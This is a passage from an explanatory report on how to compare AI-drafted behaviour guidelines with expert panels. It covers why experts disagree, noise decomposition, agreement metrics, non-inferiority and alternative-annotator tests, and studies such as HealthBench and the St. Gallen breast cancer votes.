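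Fifty-one people read both, and 41 of them personally preferred the grounded one. Almost as many preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 chose it, 2 chose the other, and 6 rated them equal. With so few readers, the true level of personal support could be from about 68 to 89 per cent, which is a clear majority even at the low end.

The advantage vanished when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time. They liked the two sets about equally and rated the grounded principles lower on fairness, 4.08 out of 5 against 4.33, even though fairness was one of the reasons people gave for preferring the grounded constitution as a whole. A principle about clear writing is fair when read alone. Lay readers can notice that a list about style leaves something out, but only if they can compare it with a list that also covers discrimination and misinformation.

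In this case their preference also matched a difference in behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained a model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of the answers from the model trained on the grounded constitution and 37 per cent of those from the other model. The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. The written reasons may not explain the lower rate of harmful suggestions, because the grounded constitution also drew on a second source, in which people mentioned safety and fairness far more often.

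Like the public votes on the medical policy, a preference of this kind is better evidence that people accept a draft than that the draft is good. It is no evidence that a draft matches what experts would write, since both constitutions came from a model and no expert took part. Bell and colleagues treat their constitution as a candidate that the people affected should still discuss and ratify.

A researcher could test how well blind preferences track the content of a clause by adding errors to one an expert wrote. In a clause about reluctant users, the researcher could remove the exception for people who live alone or change the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, polish the wording, and measure how often readers prefer the altered version to the original. If they choose it nearly half the time, a tie between the AI's clause and the expert's shows only that both are well written.

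## Why experts disagree, and what a comparison should do about it

Experts are more likely than lay readers to notice that somebody has changed 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, but they also disagree about clauses that nobody has tampered with. Suppose five of nine panel members want the assistant to urge a user once more to see a doctor, and four want it to leave the user alone. An AI's draft that tells the assistant to leave the user alone contradicts most of the panel, but how much this counts against the draft depends on why the panel split. If the four misread the case, the draft is probably wrong, but if they understood it and give more weight to the user's wishes, the draft matches a reasonable minority view.

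### Slips, gaps, facts and values

Researchers who pay people to label data for AI have long had to deal with disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a scheme by Sandri and colleagues that attributes disagreement to sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information or subjectivity. An expert panel may likewise split because its members are careless or inconsistent, or because the case leaves out something they need. Its members may also estimate the facts differently or have different values, and it helps to treat these as two separate kinds of subjectivity.

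Inconsistency is easiest to see when the same person judges the same thing twice. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states examined 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, they repeated their diagnosis 92 per cent of the time for invasive cancer but only 53 per cent of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous.

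People are inconsistent about values as well. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked 112 people recruited online which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one contested choice, the patient who would gain more years of life had spent less time on the waiting list. Participants departed from their own usual answer about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent or less when nearly everyone favoured the same patient. They were also less consistent on choices they found difficult, so carelessness is only part of the explanation. Doctors who allocate kidneys may be steadier than these lay participants, but even small inconsistencies within individuals produce disagreement between them. If two people share a preference and each independently departs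 from it 14 per cent of the time, they will disagree about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Missing information causes disagreement because people fill the gap differently. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a message containing a slur that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Whether the message is hateful depends on who wrote it, and a rater who doesn't know has to guess. Likewise, if a test case doesn't mention the user's age, one doctor may picture a student and another a pensioner.

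A survey of 139 neurosurgeons shows how far experts can differ on the facts. Williamson, Ryser and colleagues (2020), in *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury*, described a 77-year-old with a severe head injury and asked for the chance that the patient would be able to communicate and manage daily life six months later. The middle half of the answers ran from 10 per cent to 40 or 50 per cent, depending on the group. A surgeon who estimated 40 per cent had about 60 per cent lower odds of advising against an operation than one who estimated 10 per cent.

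Half of the surgeons had also seen a risk calculator's estimate, which gave a 93 per cent chance of death, a vegetative state or severe disability. In that group, 30 per cent advised against operating, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The remaining 70 per cent may have distrusted the calculator or thought that even a small chance of recovery was worth an operation. The survey doesn't show whether this disagreement was about facts or values. For a second patient, seeing the calculator's estimate made no clear difference to the surgeons' advice.

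When both sides accept the same figures, only values are left to dispute. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest those measurements, but questioned whether relief from loneliness is what we were looking for if it comes from an artificial partner. More data on loneliness would not settle that question. The podcast's speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, against 9 per cent of their factual ones, so a panel's written reasons may well omit the values behind them.

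The simplest way to find out why people disagree is to ask them. *ToxiREX* (2026) asked annotators why their analyses of toxic online comments differed. The annotators had given identical answers for between 34 and 82 per cent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified different but compatible answers, agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but valid interpretations.

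In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) draw on a review of 132 papers and interviews with ten researchers to argue that each cause of disagreement needs its own remedy. Retraining helps when people ignored clear instructions, but not when instructions are ambiguous or cases lack information. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, even though so much disagreement probably meant that the task was unclear. Researchers also rarely check for inconsistency. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive report whether annotators gave the same answers when asked again.

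### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, sorts disagreement by where it appears rather than by its cause. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when a strict judge gives longer sentences on average than a lenient one. Pattern noise is the remaining disagreement that arises because judges react differently to particular cases. A generally lenient judge may be hard on repeat offenders, for instance. Occasion noise is variation in the same judge's verdict on the same case, perhaps because of tiredness or a bad mood.

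Suppose Expert A rates the appropriateness of urging the user as 8 in one case and 6 in another, while Expert B gives 6 and 2. A averages 7 and B averages 4, which is level noise. But the gap is two points in one case and four in the other, so B is not simply three points stricter, and the difference is pattern noise. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formula that connects them:

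system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each expert's average is 1.5 points from their joint average, so the squared level noise is 2.25. The ratings are 1 point from the panel's average in one case and 2 points in the other, so the squared system noise is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. That leaves 0.25 for squared pattern noise. Occasion noise is part of pattern noise, and only repeated ratings can separate it from the rest. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which surgeons considered the same 19 cases at different times. In 12 of those cases, at least a fifth of the surgeons' opinions changed.

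The three kinds of noise correspond only loosely to the causes of disagreement. Inconsistency appears as occasion noise, but level noise can come from either an expert who overestimates the danger of every symptom or one who thinks assistants should hardly ever nag, and only the first is mistaken. Pattern noise can come from an expert who overestimates the danger of chest pain in particular, worries especially about people living alone, or pictured an older user. By measuring the noise, a researcher can learn whether to ask experts about their general attitudes or about individual cases, but not what they will answer.

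The book also calls noise a flaw, which fits its main examples. In a study of judges that Sibony and Sunstein describe, the average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years on average. This is a flaw because the length of a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge was available. A panel on values is different because the researcher may have recruited its members for their different views, in which case averaging those views away would defeat the purpose of recruiting them.

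### 60,896 judgments of AI health advice

HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, includes a lot of data on how physicians disagree about AI advice. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria that a model uses to grade answers in 5,000 health conversations. To check the grading, physicians also judged whether answers met a smaller set of 34 criteria, including ones on emergency referrals and hedging.

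*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer judged against one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas then measured how much of the variation between "yes" and "no" votes the physician and the criterion each explained. The physician explained 2.4 per cent, so hardly any physicians were generally strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8 per cent, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither explained the remaining 81.8 per cent. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

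Borgohain and Mariathas describe the leftover variation as pattern and occasion noise, but it must also include differences between individual cases, because their model has no term for them. Suppose one answer sends a user with chest pain to hospital and another recommends rest. If every physician passes the first and fails the second, the physicians agree completely, but the difference between the two answers still ends up in the leftover variation.

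By a rough calculation, physicians disagreeing about the same case account for roughly 60 per cent of all the variation, and genuine differences between answers account for a little over 20 per cent. The total variance is 0.18. The variance within a case is about 0.11, calculated as half the rate at which two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no judgment.

Even the 60 per cent could reflect very different patterns of disagreement, because 94 per cent of the cases had exactly two graders. Two physicians picked at random would disagree 22.6 per cent of the time if every case divided the profession 87 to 13, and 22.5 per cent of the time if 45 per cent of the cases divided it evenly and everybody agreed on the rest. A larger panel would nearly always produce a clear majority in the first situation, but in the second it would find no real majority on the evenly divided cases, however many physicians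 joined.

No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based mainly on the pathologists' results, that inconsistency could account for 20 to 40 per cent of the leftover disagreement. It is unlikely to explain all the disagreement, although physicians who all held the same view and slipped 13 per cent of the time would produce the same overall rate. About half of the criterion's share depended on which physician was applying it, which suggests lasting differences in how physicians read the criteria.

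The most useful result concerns missing information. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare disagreement rates across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed (%) | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 13.2 | 1 |
| **Only real medical uncertainty** | 13.4 | 1.01 |
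| **Missing context or ambiguous phrasing** | 28.0 | 2.55 |

When doctors recognise that the medical evidence is mixed, they can perhaps all accept that an answer should say so. But if the conversation doesn't say how old the user is or how long the pain has lasted, each doctor has to guess. Anyone writing test cases for a panel should therefore supply these details. Most of the disagreement would remain, however, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

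Rewriting the criteria may help even less. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested automatic rewording meant to make rubrics clearer. The rewording raised agreement among AI judges but not their agreement with people. On HealthBench, where it changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, it improved neither.

The HealthBench data also show little about disagreement over values, because the criteria already specified what a good answer should do. For example, physicians can agree that an answer nags even if they disagree about whether assistants should ever nag.

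### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts agree less when the question leaves more for them to decide. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge models' answers to medical exam questions. Given a reference answer, the physicians reached an average kappa of 0.61 on whether answers were correct. Their agreement on the questions' difficulty was only 0.21 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

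In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) left much to their experts' judgment. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After training together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist worked alone and scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Even on active listening, differences between the answers accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in scores.

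Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. On a five-point scale, their ratings of answers about suicide differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations was marginally higher than for suicide, though it also rounds to 0.60. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points, so the psychiatrists disagreed nearly as much about ADHD.

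In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was satisfied with most answers that could not. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not try again. Expert C wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores overall. Jafari and colleagues report that C also saw the most potential for harm, but this is less certain because the paper describes the harm scales in two ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm.

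The three approaches affected the scores for boundaries most. C gave a high score only if the answer included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional, so 332 of the 360 answers got a 2. A thought it was enough for an answer to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy, and gave an average of 3.8. Part of this apparent difference in values is avoidable. A rubric could have separate questions for whether the answer discloses that it comes from an AI and whether it should. The psychiatrists would presumably agree on the first question, leaving only their dispute over the second.

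Three people are enough to show that qualified experts can disagree this much after training. Jafari and colleagues claim only this, calling the result an "existence proof". The 360 answers give a precise estimate of how much these three psychiatrists disagree, but not of how much another three would. The team also chose the three for their different specialities, theoretical orientations and patients, which made disagreement more likely. With only one person per approach, the study can't separate the effect of the approach from that of the person's other habits, such as a general reluctance to give high marks.

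The interviews are also weaker evidence of why the raters disagreed than the ratings are of how much they disagreed. People who have just scored 360 answers may describe a tidier philosophy than the one they used. Nobody rated an answer twice, so the study doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from raters' own inconsistency, though inconsistency could hardly explain why C gave almost everything a 2. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, because somebody would have had to abandon a defensible position. They may be right about boundaries, but they didn't test this.

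### What to do with a split panel

Suppose nine experts consider a user with chest pain who has twice refused to see a doctor. They rate the options from 1 (leave the user alone) to 9 (urge the user again). Five experts give 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9, and the other four give 1, 1, 2 and 2. In one AI draft, the assistant urges the user again, which corresponds to an 8. In another, it mentions the danger once more and then drops the subject, which corresponds to a 5. In a third, it leaves the user alone, which corresponds to a 2. Which draft does best depends on how the researcher represents the panel's ratings.

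| Draft | Distance from the average (5.2) | Majority verdict | Experts on the same side | Any defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Urge again (8)** | 2.8 | right | 5 of 9 | accepted |
| **Mention once more (5)** | 0.2 | wrong | 0 of 9 | rejected |
| **Leave alone (2)** | 3.2 | wrong | 4 of 9 | accepted |

Averaging the experts' answers gives the best mark to the only draft that none of them wanted. Jafari and colleagues make the same objection to averaging their psychiatrists' answers, because the result matches nobody's clinical judgment. Mentioning the danger once more may be a good compromise, but the researcher would have to propose it to the experts and let them rate it to find out. Averaging is more suitable for their estimates of how often chest pain signals danger, because a number in the middle may well be closest to the truth.

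The majority verdict is clear, and it works well when a question has one right answer and experts make independent mistakes. Philipp and colleagues used it for their exam answers, adding a third physician when the first two disagreed. But if one of the five experts changed their mind, the majority verdict on the draft that leaves the user alone would change from wrong to right.

Keeping the full distribution avoids this. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend it because readers can then tell whether a model made a mistake or agreed with a minority of physicians. But estimating a distribution takes many experts. If nine randomly chosen experts split five to four, the share of the profession that favours urging the user could be anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent, and another panel might well lean the other way. Forcing experts to choose also hides whether they find both answers acceptable. And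 the distribution isn't enough to decide what an assistant should do, since an assistant that urged five users out of nine at random would match the panel's split exactly without following any expert's advice.

A practical compromise is to report one result for the cases on which experts agree and another for those on which they genuinely differ. *GrowLoop* (2026), a system for evaluating conversations, separates cases in this way. Experts were unanimous on only about half of the responses in its evaluation set. When the experts agree, a draft that departs from their judgment needs to be justified. When they differ, a single agreement score would mostly show which experts' view the draft matched.

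For those cases, the researcher can accept any answer that a reasonable expert defends. This fits *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), which found that experts judging business proposals applied different but reasonable standards. Deciding who counts as reasonable is difficult, because a varied enough panel will include someone who defends almost any answer. The researcher should therefore set the rule before seeing the AI's draft. For example, the rule might require at least two experts to defend the answer with reasons their opponents consider respectable.

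An AI could still pass every case by siding with a different expert each time, pressing one user and leaving a nearly identical one alone. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their general approach before they rate anything. A researcher could then check whether the draft follows one approach throughout and compare it with the experts who share that approach.

All four methods give more sensible results after the researcher has found out why the experts disagreed. Suppose that, of the four experts who would leave the user alone, one overlooked the chest pain. A second pictured a 20-year-old because the case didn't give an age, but the user was 65. A third put the danger at 1 in 2,000, but hospital records show 1 in 100. The fourth, who gave a 1, had all the facts right and thinks two refusals are enough.

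If everyone except that last expert changes their rating to 8 after getting the correct information, the average rises to 7.3 and the majority becomes eight to one. The draft that urges the user again then overtakes the compromise draft and is best by both measures. Leaving the user alone still has one coherent defender, so it passes if the rule requires one and fails if it requires two. The researcher should also question the five who initially wanted to urge the user, because some of them may have reached the popular answer by mistake.

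## Agreement with a panel: how to measure it and what it shows

Once a researcher knows why a panel split and which answers to accept, they can measure how well an AI's draft agrees with the experts. They can compare the draft with the experts' specification clause by clause, or apply both to the same test cases and compare the verdicts. They can also check whether the AI is confident where the experts agree and hesitant where they don't. A draft can do well on one measure and badly on another.

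### Clauses, verdicts and the spread of opinion

Suppose a panel's guideline makes 20 points and an AI's draft makes 12, of which 9 match the panel's. The draft's recall is the share of the panel's points that it covers, 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent. Its precision is the share of its own points that the panel also made, 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × 0.75 × 0.45 / (0.75 + 0.45) ≈ 0.56. It's better to report recall and precision separately, because missing half the panel's points is a different fault from adding many that the panel didn't make.

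*Concordance Between Clinical Practice Recommendations Generated by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies these measures to Vía RICA, a Spanish guideline on recovery after surgery with 103 recommendations in 17 groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own recommendations from the 617 articles the panel had used. Its precision was 0.70 to 0.81 and its F1 score 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the matching method. If the lowest precision goes with the lowest F1 score, and the highest with the highest, the model covered only about 54 to 60 per cent of the panel's recommendations. Part of the reason is that the model wrote three to eight recommendations per group, however many the panel had written.

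Measuring agreement also requires deciding which recommendations match. An automatic text-similarity measure could not tell recommendations apart within a narrow medical field, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 499 borderline pairs. Its kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.57 with one clinician and 0.88 with another, while the two clinicians reached 0.64 with each other. These results are respectable, but the same model had written the recommendations.

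Even a perfect match between clauses doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. A panel and an AI might write the same ten clauses, including "protect the user's safety" and "respect the user's refusal", but the panel might give priority to safety and the AI to refusal. Precision and recall would both be 100 per cent, but the two documents would lead to opposite verdicts whenever these two clauses conflict. If they conflict in 40 of 100 test cases, the verdicts would agree in only 60. Verdicts could also differ if the panel and the AI set different thresholds for danger within a single clause.

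Verdicts are therefore the better unit for judging what an assistant will do, although the agreement rate depends heavily on which cases are used. If only 5 of the 100 cases were conflicts, the same two documents would agree 95 per cent of the time. Comparing clauses afterwards is still useful for finding which ones caused the disagreements.

The third measure uses the whole spread of expert opinion. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 166 items that studies of this surgery might have to report, all of which a Delphi panel of 77 surgeons had already voted on. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.71 with the share of surgeons who endorsed each item, so items the models rated higher tended to have more support among the surgeons.

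The models were much worse at recognising which items lacked the surgeons' support. The published Delphi results class each item as strong agreement, moderate agreement or no consensus, and İyigün and colleagues found that the models' ratings fell into the right category only 51 to 52 per cent of the time. The surgeons had strongly agreed on 82 of the 166 items, so a model that endorsed every item would have scored 49 per cent. The real models came close to doing that, placing 81 to 96 per cent of their ratings in the top two of five categories. All three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons supported.

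A model with this habit could draft a specification that covers nearly all of a panel's clauses just by including everything plausible. But the habit depends partly on how the researcher asks. In a smaller test on 40 items, when the models had to reply with a single digit, the share of top ratings fell by 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 15 for Gemini 3 Pro, but hardly at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

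### Leaving one expert out

Whichever unit the researcher chooses, an agreement of 75 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how closely an expert would agree with the panel. Researchers usually find this out with a leave-one-out comparison. They remove one expert from the panel, then measure how well that expert and the AI each agree with the remaining experts. They repeat this for every expert and compare the two averages.

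Removing an expert from the panel before measuring their agreement with it matters because otherwise they are partly compared with themselves. If five experts decided every case by tossing a coin, each would match the majority of the five 69 per cent of the time. An AI that also tossed a coin would match it 50 per cent of the time, so it would appear 19 points worse than the experts even though all of them were guessing.

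Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a comparison to check an AI judge in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. They hired 162 people online to say which of two answers better followed a set of written principles. Individuals agreed with the majority of the others 52 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, while Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human majority 73 to 79 per cent of the time. Without the figures for individuals, 73 per cent might have looked like a poor result for the model.

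The comparison doesn't rule out a consistent bias in the AI judge, however. The team was testing a new training method, and the human majority preferred its answers in 85 per cent of comparisons, while the AI judge preferred them in 91 per cent. Bell, Zhang and their co-authors acknowledge that this difference could be a slight bias. An AI can agree with people more often than they agree with one another and still err mostly in one direction. A researcher would see this only by looking at the cases where the AI and the people disagree.

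### Showing that the AI is not much worse

Studies often conclude that an AI is as good as experts because they found no significant difference. A small test provides almost no support for that conclusion, because it can easily miss a real difference. An example is a test that leaves out one expert and compares both that expert and the AI with the remaining experts on 100 cases.

| | Expert matches the others | Expert doesn't match |
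|---|---|---|
| **AI matches the others** | 60 | 11 |
| **AI doesn't match** | 14 | 15 |

The AI matches in 71 cases and the expert in 74. Only the 25 cases in which exactly one of them matches can separate the two. When the true difference is small, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 9.8 points either side of the observed difference, from the AI being 13 points worse than an expert to 7 points better. The difference isn't significant, but this doesn't show that the AI is as good as an expert, because the data are also consistent with it being 13 points worse.

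A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets the largest acceptable shortfall, say 5 points, and the AI passes only if the interval excludes shortfalls that large or larger. The AI fails here, and it would fail even if it tied the expert exactly, because the interval would still reach down to almost 10 points worse. With 100 cases, it would have to beat the expert by about 5 points to pass.

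The remedy is more cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, the researcher needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.05 + d)²

where d is the AI's true lead over the expert. The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent interval and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance.

| True position of the AI | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| **2 points better than the expert** | about 400 |
| **Equal to the expert** | about 785 |
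| **2 points worse** | about 2,180 |

The cases must also differ from one another. A hundred variations on the same chest pain case provide much less information than a hundred separate problems. Calibration questions are likewise less informative when a single unexpected event affects the answers to several of them.

A single margin counts all mismatches equally. An AI that is 4 points worse may be acceptable if the gap comes from nagging too often, but not if it comes from ignoring heart attacks, so dangerous cases need a separate, much stricter requirement.

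### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the leave-one-out comparison with a margin to decide whether a model can replace people who label data. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people judge the same cases, usually 50 to 100, and so does the model.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each case, they calculate what share of the others agree with the model and what share agree with the person left out.
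3. They count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. They test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε. If it is, the model "wins" against that person.
5. They repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

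A model can "win" even if it does slightly worse than the expert. Suppose the model is closer to the others in 12 cases out of 100, the expert is closer in 18, and they tie in 70. Counting ties for both, the model's rate is 82 per cent and the expert's is 88. With a margin of 0.2, the model wins, because its 6-point deficit is 14 points inside the margin and the standard error is only about 5.5 points. With a margin of 0.1, the deficit is 4 points inside, which is less than one standard error, so the model doesn't win.

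Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, since experts cost more and replacing them saves more. This makes sense for labelling data but seems backwards for guidance on how an assistant should behave, because people consult experts when mistakes have serious consequences. The paper allows other margins if the researcher can justify them, and mentions the consequences of mistakes as one consideration.

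The choice of margin largely determines the result. Across ten datasets, almost every model failed when the margin was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3. With a wide margin, 50 to 100 cases can be enough. In the earlier example, widening the margin from 5 to 20 points would reduce the number of cases needed from 785 to about 50.

A passing average can also hide failures on particular qualities. In one dataset, experts rated ten qualities of the emotional support that six models gave to queer young people. All six models passed on sensitivity, but all six failed on four other qualities. These failures often involved emotional intelligence or an understanding of context, which a specification would also need. The models are about two years old, but the case for testing each quality separately still holds.

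Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the answers are categories, a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority's answer. This scoring is appropriate if the majority is the best available guide to a right answer. On a question of values, it means the highest-scoring model never sides with the minority, however good the minority's reasons are.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a version that works when different people judge different cases. It repeatedly draws three human answers per case, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. To pass, a model may by default raise disagreement by at most a tenth. In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35 per cent of model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt and 47 per cent with the best prompt for each.

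The margin in this test grows as people disagree more. If human agreement is 0.9 on a chance-corrected scale, a model can pass even if replacing a person with it lowers agreement by 0.01. If human agreement is only 0.2, the permitted drop is 0.08, or 40 per cent of the original agreement. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that even a model answering at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2. By that standard, the test would be of little use for several of the qualities on which the three psychiatrists disagreed strongly.

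They also ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups of people who had rated the safety of conversations. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Pooling a panel whose members hold different values could hide the same problem, so a researcher should also compare the AI with each group of members who share similar values.

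### When more than one answer is defensible

All these tests treat an expert's answer as the only one the expert accepts, even when the expert finds two answers equally acceptable and has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects comparisons between AI judges.

Suppose 60 of 100 cases have one right answer. In the other 40, every expert would accept either pressing the user or leaving them alone, but when forced to choose, they all press, perhaps out of professional caution. One AI gets all 60 clear cases right but leaves the user alone in the other 40. A second AI presses in those 40 but gets 15 of the clear cases wrong.

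| | Agreement with forced answers | Agreement with any acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI** | 60% | 100% |
| **Second AI** | 85% | 85% |

The second AI makes all the real mistakes but scores better on the forced answers. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiment, five commercial models judged whether online comments were toxic. The model that the usual methods ranked best performed up to 34 per cent worse than the one selected by methods that allowed for several reasonable answers. That figure comes from one subject and only five models, but the same mechanism would also apply to choosing between two drafts of a specification.

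Collecting more forced-choice answers won't solve the problem. If 70 per cent of experts choose "press", it may be that 70 per cent firmly believe in pressing and 30 per cent firmly oppose it, or that 40 per cent firmly believe in it and the other 60 per cent accept both answers and split evenly. The forced answers are the same in both situations, but an AI that leaves the user alone contradicts 70 per cent of the experts in the first and 40 per cent in the second.

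The researcher can instead ask each expert to tick every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call each expert's selections a response set. Response sets also show whether a compromise would satisfy a split panel. Experts who want to avoid an argument may tick everything, so it's sensible to ask for a favourite as well.

### 81 questions about breast cancer

The closest thing to a full test on questions without known answers comes from the St. Gallen breast cancer conference, where specialists vote on treatments for which the evidence is unclear. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda (2026) took 81 multiple-choice questions from the 2025 conference. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each answered every question once. They were told to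 use only evidence published by the end of February 2025, just before the conference.

The models chose the panel's favourite answer 58.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have done so 29.8 per cent of the time, given the number of options per question. The gap of about 29 points has a confidence interval from 21 to 36, so the models clearly did better than chance. On the 66 questions with at least three options, the models chose one of the panel's top two answers 77 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

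After correcting for chance, the models agreed with the panel more on questions with five or more options than on yes-or-no questions, although their raw agreement was lower. They matched the panel on 43 per cent of questions with five or more options, where guessing would give 19 per cent, and on 65 per cent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The advantage over guessing on yes-or-no questions was not statistically significant, though there were only 15 of them.

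The models agreed with the experts more often when the experts' consensus was stronger. Oseledchyk and colleagues measured consensus on a scale from 0, for votes spread as evenly as possible, to 100, for unanimity. If 60 per cent of experts choose the favourite, consensus is 20 on a question with two options and 47 on one with four. Each extra point raised the odds of agreement by about 4 per cent, so a 50-point increase multiplied them by about seven. The models matched the favourite less than half the time when consensus was weak, and 75 to 100 per cent of the time when it was nearly unanimous.

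Oseledchyk and colleagues infer that the models mostly amplify the prevailing evidence. That may be true, but a human panellist would show a similar pattern. A panellist picked at random matches the favourite 45 per cent of the time when it gets 45 per cent of the votes, and 95 per cent of the time when it gets 95 per cent. The study compares the models with guessing, not with individual experts, so we can't tell whether 58.6 per cent is better or worse than an ordinary panellist would have managed. The published votes would allow that comparison.

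The most interesting part of the study is a review of the disagreements. On 40 questions, no more than two of the four models had chosen the panel's favourite. A breast cancer specialist read the models' reasoning and sorted these questions into three groups:

- **Knowledge gaps (18 questions).** The models had missed or misread evidence. Nine of these questions concerned one class of drugs, and on seven of those no model cited an important trial, even though one model used the same trial correctly elsewhere.
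- **Defensible alternatives (14 questions).** The reasoning was sound but gave priority to different considerations.
- **Insights (8 questions).** The models preferred an option that fitted the evidence and that the panel had given too little weight. On two questions, for instance, they favoured hormone treatment over chemotherapy before surgery for a slow-growing type of tumour.

More than half of the disagreements were therefore not clear mistakes, though an agreement score alone would have counted all 40 against the models. But 18 knowledge gaps in 81 questions is a lot for a system that might draft guidance, and they are hard for a non-specialist to spot.

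One reviewer did the sorting, an author of the study who knew how both the panel and the models had answered. Some of the labels are debatable. One "insight" arose because all four models judged patients' eligibility for a drug by the cancer's stage after initial treatment, whereas the trials had used the stage before it. The reviewer still thought the models had raised a reasonable case for less treatment. Nobody reviewed the 41 questions on which most models agreed with the panel to see whether the models had reached the right answer for bad reasons.

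The study is also a poor basis for ranking the models. All four chose the same option on only 29 questions, and some answers could have changed if they had been asked again. The models have all since been replaced or withdrawn.

### Studies that report near-complete agreement

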